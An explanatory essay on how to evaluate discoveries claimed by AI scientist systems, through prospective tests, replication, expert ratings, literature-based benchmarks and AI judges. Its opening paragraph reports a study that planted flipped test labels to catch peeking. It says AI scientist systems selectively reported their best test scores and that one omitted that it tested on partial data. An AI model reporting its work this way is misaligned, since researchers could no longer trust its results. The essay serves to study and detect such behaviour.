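A checker who controls the data can flip some of the test labels to check whether an AI system has looked at them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels before giving the data to two AI scientist systems. A system that hasn't seen the flipped labels can't be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, so a clearly higher score suggests that it has. Neither system had looked at the test labels. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% against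 a ceiling of 70%, but it had tested on only part of the data, which its paper didn't mention. Both systems also tended to pick the experiments with the best test scores for their papers, even when the training and validation results were poor.

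## Testing a claim by new experiments and replication

A claim can fit existing data because it is true, because the AI system had already seen the answer, or because the system tried analyses until one worked. A prospective test, which fixes the prediction before the data that will test it exist, makes the last two explanations much less likely. A model can't train on measurements that haven't been made, and an analysis tuned to the noise in old data will usually do worse on new data. CASP's protein-structure contests work this way. The number of attempts still matters, because a team can run ten prospective tests and publish only the one that succeeded.

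### What a prospective test needs

Suppose an AI scientist proposes ten existing drugs that might reduce scarring in liver cells. The table lists the parts of a good test and the rival explanation each part helps to exclude.

| Part of the test | In this example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed in advance | A dated file listing the drugs, the doses and the reduction in scarring that counts as success | The team moved the threshold after seeing the results |
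| Positive control | A drug that already reduces scarring in these cells | The test could not have detected an effect |
| Negative control | The same liquid without any drug | The cells would have improved anyway |
| Comparison candidates | Ten drugs drawn at random and ten picked by an expert | Most drugs would pass this test |
| Blinding | Coded tubes, so the person measuring the scars doesn't know which drug is which | Expectations influenced the measurements |
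| Independent laboratory | A second team with its own cells and chemicals | A fault in one laboratory produced the result |

The comparison candidates serve as a null model. Seven successes out of ten would be impressive if only one in ten randomly chosen drugs passed, but not if six in ten did.

Blinding matters most when someone has to judge the outcome by eye. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average.

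### Co-Scientist's drugs for liver scarring

Co-Scientist is a Google DeepMind agent that has several subagents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz picked two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regrowth, while neither of Peltz's helped.

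This prospective test compared Co-Scientist's picks with an expert's, but it covered only five drugs, three chosen by Co-Scientist and two by the expert. If two of the five drugs work and both sides are equally good at choosing, there is a 3 in 10 chance that both working drugs are among Co-Scientist's three. Even if all three of Co-Scientist's picks worked and neither of the expert's did, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in ten. If two-thirds of Co-Scientist's picks worked and only a fifth of an expert's did, a study would need roughly 20 drugs from each side to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

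The small number of drugs weakens the claim that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert, but not the claim that each drug reduces fibrosis in these cells. That second claim depends on how many cell samples the team measured and how well. Neither claim yet shows whether the drugs would help patients. It is also doubtful that the picks were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis.

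### A match with an unpublished result

Co-Scientist's other well-known success was a test against an unpublished answer. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that can carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was the team's conclusion, that these pieces of DNA acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Penadés asked Google whether the system had had access to his computer, and Google DeepMind says it had not.

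Keeping the answer unpublished prevents a system from repeating it, but clues can still be public. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements take virus tails, and that Co-Scientist had received the paper. At the time, the researchers believed the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The missing step was that the elements could also use tails from outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found that step more easily because it did not apply a restriction the researchers had accepted. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

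Both accounts can be true. To test how much the paper helped, someone could run Co-Scientist many times with and without it, and give the same material to microbiologists who don't know the answer. If most of the microbiologists also ranked the tail explanation first, the match would be weak evidence of unusual ability. It would also help to know how many other scientists had tried the system on unpublished results and found no match. Whatever the outcome, the evidence that the explanation is true comes from the Imperial team's experiments.

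### Protein binders from two outside laboratories

The largest of these tests involved minibinders, small proteins designed to attach tightly to a target protein. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving two Claude models a long prompt, a library of papers, existing protein-design programs and a lot of computing power. The models chose where to attach to each target, generated designs, and selected 30 per target in each set-up. The companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

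| Set-up | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

Altogether, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. This is strong evidence that the models can produce working binders, because there were many designs and they were fixed before outside laboratories tested them. Anthropic also reports that none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind, so the true success rate for that target is probably below about 3%. A sixteenth target gave no usable result because the protein clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately. Anthropic left it out of the count, which is reasonable for an inconclusive test as long as readers know about it.

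The comparison with other designers is weaker. Anthropic calculated a typical success rate of 10–15% from a public database of earlier designs. Many of those designs had other targets, and success on Claude's targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the average depends heavily on the mix of targets. The comparison between the last two rows of the table has a similar problem, because two of the targets appeared only in the one-target sessions.

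Comparing results on a single target avoids this difficulty. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound in the one-target set-up, against 3.7% of entries in an earlier Adaptyv competition. Its top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the best of the competition's 245 entries. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but a difference in computing power might explain part of it. To measure what Claude itself adds, a laboratory would test its designs alongside those of a specialist and a fixed script, all produced with the same programs and the same amount of computing.

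A later campaign used a stricter definition of success. In Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), the same two companies tested 211 designs. According to InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026), a design had to bind consistently in both laboratories, reach a set binding strength and show no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein. The last condition excludes proteins that bind indiscriminately. Of the 211 designs, 17 (8%) passed, including none of those meant to bind several toxins at once. Among 60 designs for single toxins, 11 (18%) passed. The targets differ from those in the first campaign, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the success rate comes from the stricter definition.

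### One announcement, several claims

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from its new biology laboratory. The finding, reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), concerns a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic last changed the page on 28 October, and it still describes a "novel enzyme system" that Claude discovered "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Those phrases combine claims about the system's biology, its novelty and Claude's independence.

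In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a partner gene and an array of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, next to the enzyme's gene. They call the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, also has an array of repeats. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that ART arrays hold 3 to 21 copies of the repeat and lack the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays.

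| Claim | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The array sits beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences | Other researchers repeating the search, with a null model for how often repeats occur beside other genes |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests, and published data from one virus in which they made up as much as 8% of viral RNA | The same RNAs in another laboratory and in other viruses |
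| The enzyme is active | Not shown | DNA copying by the purified enzyme, and none by a version with its active site disabled |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Not shown | DNA copies of the RNAs in infected cells, which disappear when the enzyme is disabled |
| The system helps the virus | Function unknown | Viruses that do worse without the system and recover when it is put back |
| Nobody had found it before | Disputed | Earlier papers, or dated records of unpublished work |
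| Claude found it independently | Disputed | Full session records and an outside check of the training data |

Much of the argument about whether this was a "discovery" comes from treating the claims in the table as one. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article in which biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. By that standard the ART work is a promising lead, though the observations in the first two rows can still be correct and useful.

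Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the pattern was new. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that his unpublished doctoral work described it first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects statements from both sides. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and says his team has known about the repeats for more than a year. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew of these systems. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, but acknowledges that previous studies had identified the enzyme.

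These statements are compatible if "novel" means new to the published literature, but not if it means that no scientist had seen the pattern. Dated notebooks, computer files or messages from Copenhagen could settle whether any scientist had seen it before. Mestre's account also supports the first row of the table, because it means that another group saw the repeats.

One question about independence is how much Anthropic's scientists did. Constantin describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours across 949 agent sessions, without human input after the initial brief. The agents filed 19 reports, and ART came from a side path in which one agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's post says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report says they directed the analysis in a second phase. Dario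 Amodei, the company's chief executive, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. There is therefore better evidence that the search was autonomous than that the whole study was.

The other question is whether Claude learned about the repeats from Mestre. His team had used Claude for coding and drafting and had shared unpublished information with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he thinks the finding matched his team's work. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

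Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That explains how Claude could have noticed the array without having heard of it, but a transcript can't show whether something in training made the agent more likely to look there. An outside auditor could search the training data for the Copenhagen team's sequences and for its nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons". Researchers could also repeat the search with a model trained before the conversations took place, or plant invented arrays beside other genes and count how many the agents notice. A high count would show that agents can find such arrays without a leak, though it wouldn't rule out a leak in this case.

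### What a failed test shows

Suppose a laboratory purifies the ART enzyme, gives it RNA and detects no DNA copies. How far this should lower confidence in the enzyme's activity depends mainly on the test's power to detect real activity. With a prior probability of 0.5, a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the probability that the claim is true after a failed test is:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30

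The claim is now less likely to be true, but it is far from refuted. A successful replication would have raised its probability to 0.92. The table gives the results for other levels of statistical power.

| Power | Probability of the claim after one failure | After two independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

A positive control, such as a known reverse transcriptase tested in the same run, can raise the power. Suppose the assay breaks down a quarter of the time and detects 80% of active enzymes when it works, which gives the power of 0.6. If the known enzyme produces DNA, the assay worked, and a negative result for the enzyme in question lowers the claim's probability from 0.5 to about 0.17. If the known enzyme produces no DNA, the run is uninformative and the probability stays at 0.5.

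With the numbers above, a claim with one success and one failure still has a 0.83 probability of being true, because false claims rarely pass this test and true ones often fail it. However, that calculation needs an accurate false-positive rate, and the rate would be higher for a laboratory that tried several versions of the assay before reporting the success.

### The experimenter's regress

Defenders of a claim can always say that a failed experiment was a bad experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins studied one such dispute in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, and they disagreed about whose detectors were good. Collins called this circular problem the experimenter's regress. A good detector gives the right result, but physicists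 can't know whether the right result is a signal or no signal until they know whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and they need a good detector to find that out.

Collins concluded that experiments alone can't settle disputes over whether a replication was done properly, and that scientists end these disputes partly by judging one another's competence and credibility. If he is right, a report that an AI system's claim "failed to replicate" partly reflects which scientists have the better reputation.

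The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied in "How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress" (1994) that physicists had other grounds for judging the detectors. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars and checking that the pulses registered. Their analysis method picked out these pulses better than Weber's. When some critics applied Weber's method to their own data, they still found no waves. They also found mistakes in his work. He had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and one in Rochester, New York, but the two laboratories' clocks used different time standards, so the matching signals were more than four hours apart.

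Collins still objects that a calibration pulse only stands in for the unknown signal. Weber could argue that real waves had a different shape, one that his analysis was better at detecting. The same limit applies to the signals LIGO plants in its detectors. But each defence like this adds a claim that someone can test, and Weber's critics had tested several. The waves LIGO detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to register.

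For the ART enzyme, a known reverse transcriptase serves the same purpose as the calibration pulse. A skeptic of a negative result could fairly object that the new enzyme may need its partner protein or its own short RNAs to work. The laboratory can add both and repeat the test. If the result is still negative, the objection becomes less convincing each time the skeptic suggests another missing ingredient without evidence.

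### Repeating a successful test

A successful experiment also needs repeating, but a repeat of the same size can easily fail by chance. If a result only just reached the 0.05 significance threshold, an identical study has about a 50% chance of reaching it again, even if the true effect equals the first estimate. For a first result with p = 0.005, the chance is about 80%. First estimates also tend to be too high, as the shrunken effects in SCORE suggest, so the second study should usually be larger.

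The errors a repeat test can reveal depend on who runs it and how. A second run with the same batch of cells checks for chance variation. Another laboratory using its own cells can reveal contamination or an undocumented step. A different method can reveal a fault in the first method that exact repeats would reproduce. The two companies that tested the scorpion binders made the proteins by different methods, but both measured binding with surface plasmon resonance, which tracks how strongly molecules attach and how quickly they separate. Their agreement is good evidence against a bad batch of protein but weaker evidence against a flaw in the measurement technique.

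### Cost and delay

AI systems have made hypotheses easier to produce, but most experiments are no easier to run. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Mihai Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

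The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users of AI. A growing backlog can also have causes other than AI, such as less funding for laboratory work. But the results fit what happens in individual projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that physical testing of proteins still takes weeks, whatever software designed them.

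Automated laboratories can run more tests. Their robots can work at night, record every failure, and include controls and random comparison candidates at little extra cost. Google DeepMind sees these laboratories as one way to relieve the shortage, but adds that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The A-Lab also showed that a robot can make samples faster than its software can reliably identify them.

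AI may also speed up the analysis of results. In one test by Anthropic, Claude calculated the purity of a chemical sample as 96.4% from a contract laboratory's raw files, and the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. The analysis took Claude 19 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The test covered only one routine sample, and much of the four days was probably waiting time.

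### Choosing which claims to test

Laboratories can save money by running a cheap test first. Suppose an AI scientist proposes 100 drugs, 10 of which would work in animals. A cell test costs $1,000 and an animal test costs $50,000. The cell test passes 80% of the drugs that would work in animals and 20% of the others.

| Plan | Drugs tested in animals | Total cost | Working drugs among them | Cost per working drug |
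|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything in animals | 100 | $5 million | 10 | $500,000 |
| Test in cells first | 26 | $1.4 million | 8 | $175,000 |

The first plan finds two more working drugs but costs $3.6 million more, which might still be worthwhile for a disease with no treatment. Cost per success is a poor guide on its own because it favours easily tested claims over important ones.

A test is most valuable when its result would change what someone does next. If a hospital will go on using a drug whatever the result, another small study of it has little value. For ART, researchers should probably test whether the enzyme is active before they test most ideas about what it does, because many of those ideas depend on it being active.

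Estimating the chance that a proposal will succeed requires a record of how the system's earlier proposals fared. Zitnik and colleagues say the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is still often anecdotal, and propose that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it. If laboratories test only the proposals that a system ranks highest, that record can't show whether those proposals succeed more often than the rest. A laboratory with room for 50 tests could use 40 for the top proposals and draw the other 10 at random from the rest. If the random ones succeeded just as often over several rounds, the laboratory could ignore the ranking.

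## Using experts, published literature or AI judges in place of a test

Even a laboratory that can run 50 tests leaves most of an AI scientist's proposals untested. People decide which of the rest to believe, fund or drop by asking experts, searching the published literature or having an AI judge score them. These substitutes are faster and cheaper than experiments, but each measures something other than whether a claim is true.

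### Scientists rating AI hypotheses about their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses about their own research. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle the authors had tried to solve, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background text that came too close to stating one of those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

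Each author received five hypotheses about their paper and knew that AI had written them. The authors rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their own willingness to pursue it. In total, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The team didn't test any of the hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether those rated higher for "probability of being true" are true more often than those rated lower.

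Authors preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a similarity score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On average, a 0.1 increase in this score was associated with ratings on the nine-point scale that were 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. The same increase was associated with a 0.13 rise in willingness to pursue the idea, even with the other three ratings held constant.

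This preference may be a bias, but it may also reflect knowledge. By the time a paper appears, its authors have usually tested their hypothesis, and often the data supported it. A similar AI hypothesis would then deserve a high probability rating. Distinguishing bias from knowledge would require outcomes for hypotheses that the raters had not already tested.

Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea also depends on more than its quality. Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing than others to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. Scientists were also cautious, in that an extra point of rated probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, while an extra point of novelty raised it by only 0.12. A laboratory that tests whatever its experts want to pursue will therefore mostly test safe ideas.

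The AI models rarely proposed substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug doesn't change blood pressure. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

The 0.8% is a rough figure because the program that identified null hypotheses had an error rate of about 0.5% in its own tests. But the same program judged the models' hypotheses, so its errors probably don't explain the gap. The gap could also arise because authors often know their early results when they write down a hypothesis, while the models had none. But it remained when models got the paper's introduction or could search the web. Anyone who takes hypotheses only from AI systems will therefore seldom see one suggesting that an accepted effect doesn't exist.

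Only about 6 scientists took part for every 100 preprints. They resembled non-respondents on every trait the team could observe, but people who dislike AI may have been less likely to respond.

### How often expert opinion is right

Replication projects can be used to compare expert opinion with outcomes. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers had bet in prediction markets on whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The final market prices correctly predicted 73% of the results. About half the findings replicated, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

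That result comes from pooling the opinions of many researchers, who were judging published findings and had access to the original data and methods. A single expert judging an untested AI hypothesis has less information. Specialists can do poorly even when the answer is in the literature. In the DeepFact study, specialists working alone labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

Expert ratings of reports by Kosmos, the AI scientist that Nusrat and Nusrat audited, show how much such judgments depend on what the expert can check. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who introduced Kosmos in 2025, had independent scientists assess 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the share varied by type of statement. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and the total.

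| Type of statement | Judged accurate | What the expert could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) | The data and a repeat of the analysis |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) | The original papers |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 57.9% (11 of 19) | Mostly the expert's own knowledge |

Interpretations had the lowest score, although they are usually the reason for reading such a report. There were only 19 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. The score is also harder to interpret than the other two, because an expert who rejects an interpretation may simply disagree with it, whereas one who repeats an analysis and gets a different number has found an error.

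The overall 79.4% can mislead a reader whose conclusion depends on several statements. If a conclusion needs one statement of each of the three types to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

### Published relations as an answer key

The published literature can supply an answer key without new experiments or raters. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a benchmark called TruthHypo from PubTator 3.0, a database of relations that software has extracted from biomedical papers. A typical entry records that a certain chemical lowers the activity of a certain gene. They made the answer key in four steps:

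1. They put relations from papers published before 2023 in a "seen" set that models could consult.
2. They put relations from papers published from 2024 onwards in an "unseen" set, and removed any pair that was also in the seen set.
3. They kept only the unseen relations that more than one paper reported.
4. They added pairs for which the database lists no relation and labelled them "no relation".

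Each of the 2,024 questions names a pair, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model has to choose between two opposite kinds of relation and no relation. GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, got 61.8% right from memory and 67.0% when it could also use the older relations and older papers. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would get 41%.

Xiong and colleagues also scored whether models could tell that a relation exists, whatever its direction, and concluded that models are better at this. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's proposed links that are in the key with the share of the key's links that the model proposed. Two-thirds of the pairs have a link, so a null model that answered "related" every time would score:

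(2 × 0.667 × 1) / (0.667 + 1) = 0.80

From memory, GPT-4o scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.72 on the three types of question, so it did little better than this null model on one type and worse on the other two. On the older relations and papers it scored 0.90, 0.83 and 0.86, which is evidence of some real ability.

The label "no relation" means only that the database lists no such relation. If a chemical affects a gene but nobody has published this, a model that predicts the effect is marked wrong. Such errors may have little effect on TruthHypo's scores if most of its unrelated pairs really are unrelated. They matter much more when someone uses a database to check an AI scientist's own proposals. If 20 out of 100 unpublished proposals are true, the system still scores zero because the database lists none of them, while a system that repeats 100 well-known relations scores 100 without discovering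 anything.

Requiring more than one paper to support a claim removes isolated mistakes but keeps those that several papers repeat. Suppose 20 laboratories test a link that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and publish only positive results. At least two papers will report the link 26% of the time, which is enough to put it in the answer key. Such errors are more likely when laboratories use the same faulty chemical or repeat an earlier paper's claim.

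The attention a paper receives is an even weaker guide to whether its claims are true. *TastyBench*, a benchmark of research judgement, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, as a measure of how much they helped their field. But in 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. Citation speed can also underrate important work, such as Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's 2005 paper on modified RNA, which attracted little attention for years before it became a basis for COVID-19 vaccines.

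### Splitting the literature by date

TruthHypo splits relations by publication date to keep models from recalling the answers. If a model's training data ended in 2023 and a relation first appeared in print in 2024, the model should have to infer it. Xiong and colleagues say all four of their models were trained on knowledge available before 2024. A newer model may have been trained on the 2024 papers, so its score on the same questions could partly measure recall.

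Splitting findings by publication date at the end of a model's training data is less reliable when the developer doesn't disclose that data. The announced end date may not cover later rounds of training, and a finding can circulate as a preprint, conference talk or patent long before the journal article that dates it in the database. One check is to compare accuracy on relations published shortly before and after the announced date. A sharp fall would suggest that the model had memorized the earlier ones.

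Bao and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out arXiv, a preprint server whose papers are a common source of training data. They also searched for 8,000 random paragraphs from their preprints in a sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found no real matches. The sample had 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.3% of Dolma's roughly three trillion. If each of the 8,000 paragraphs had appeared once in Dolma, a random sample of that size would have contained about 27 of them. Finding none is good evidence that most were absent, but up to about 11% could have been there. The search also provides little evidence about the private training data of commercial models.

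Waiting for new papers is safer. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far short on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates what a research community will do, so models get credit for predicting fashionable mistakes and none for good ideas that nobody pursued in 2026.

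### AI judges and experts

An AI judge can score thousands of hypotheses in the time an expert takes to read one. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists and compared the ratings. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web did best, but no model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. At 0.35, a judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

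Disagreement among experts limits how high this correlation can be. If two experts' ratings of the same hypothesis correlated at 0.4, even a judge whose ratings matched the average opinion of the whole field would correlate with one expert's ratings at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. The best judge's correlation with the experts' shared opinion may therefore be higher than 0.35, though still well below 1.

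The judges also gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle of the scale, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Like GPT-4's exaggerated effect sizes, this fault can occur even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose experts rate four hypotheses 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an AI judge rates them 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6. A laboratory that rejects everything below 5 would reject two hypotheses using the experts' ratings and none using the judge's. Ranking the hypotheses and taking the top few would avoid this problem.

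AI judges rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The survey neither supports nor contradicts this preference, because experts rated only the AI hypotheses. A fair test would have independent scientists rate both kinds without knowing who wrote them.

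Asking AI judges to choose the better of two hypotheses worked somewhat better than asking them for scores, and they then agreed with the scientist 53–61% of the time. But their choices changed when the team reworded the question. AI judges can also reward answers that don't depend on the data.

AI judges may be better suited to a narrower task. KnowHD, which Xiong and colleagues built alongside TruthHypo, splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into single claims, retrieves older papers or database entries about each, and has a language model decide whether they support it. A hypothesis with four of its five claims supported scores 0.8. The scores helped pick out hypotheses that matched TruthHypo's answer key. But a hypothesis that departs from earlier work tends to have fewer supported claims, whether or not it is true.

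### What a trained reward model learned

Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a reward model, which is a model that learns to score outputs the way people do. They started with Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and showed it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The model gives each hypothesis a score *r*, and the training method assumes that the probability of a scientist preferring hypothesis A to hypothesis B is:

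1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' choices as probable as possible, and separates the scores more when the ratings were further apart.

On pairs held out from training, the biology version picked the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. The best ready-made reward model got 49%, 55% and 53%, so the training taught the model something about scientists' preferences that general models had not learned.

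The team also reports that its model scored higher than the rate at which human reviewers agreed with each other, which was 61% across 26,731 conference submissions. The two figures aren't closely comparable, because the reviewers judged whole papers, mostly in other fields, and each paper had different reviewers. The result doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than a scientist would.

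The model also did not learn which hypotheses are true, because its training data contained only opinions. It probably learned the raters' preference for familiar ideas as well. Suppose experts pick the true hypothesis from a pair 70% of the time, and the model agrees with them 67% of the time. If the model is as likely to disagree with the experts when they are right as when they are wrong, it picks the true hypothesis in 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.30 of cases, or about 57%.

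A laboratory can check whether a judge's scores are useful by testing some low-ranked proposals as well as high-ranked ones, as it can with an AI scientist's own ranking. If 40% of the top half and 15% of the bottom half work, the laboratory would need to test about 50 randomly chosen proposals from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Alignment research and TASTE

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often has no outcome to check against, since a proposal may concern systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses expert opinion as the answer key for a test of how well AI models judge research proposals.

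Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for experiments on AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement was 49% overall but 68% when researchers said they were strongly confident, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. The discussion therefore seems to have helped only when researchers were already fairly sure.

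Baig and colleagues kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often one proposal could appear, and 92 pairs remained. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

Researchers who share a mistaken view of what works can agree often and still be wrong. If instead they judge independently, one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *q*, then two researchers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Under those assumptions, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' actual accuracy is unknown.

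The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% roughly two times in five, so the overall score alone is weak evidence of skill. A discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong provides better evidence, reporting that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway.

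The lowest-scoring model matched only about 41% of the labels. A score below 50% can be due to chance on a test this small, since guessing on 92 pairs can produce scores from about 40% to 60%. It can also mean that a model consistently rewards something the experts ignored, as Fable 5 seems to have done on those 18 pairs.

A reader in the same LessWrong discussion objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers' initial agreement of 53% doesn't show that a single researcher would beat Fable 5, though it comes from a harder set of proposal pairs.

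### Research with and without outcomes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three broad kinds of alignment research and expects some to be much easier to evaluate than others.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical score | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Experiments, and judgement about what they mean | Finding out how a model represents a concept internally |
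| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which future dangers matter most |

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He is therefore fairly optimistic about handing experimental alignment research to AI systems, which could then help develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

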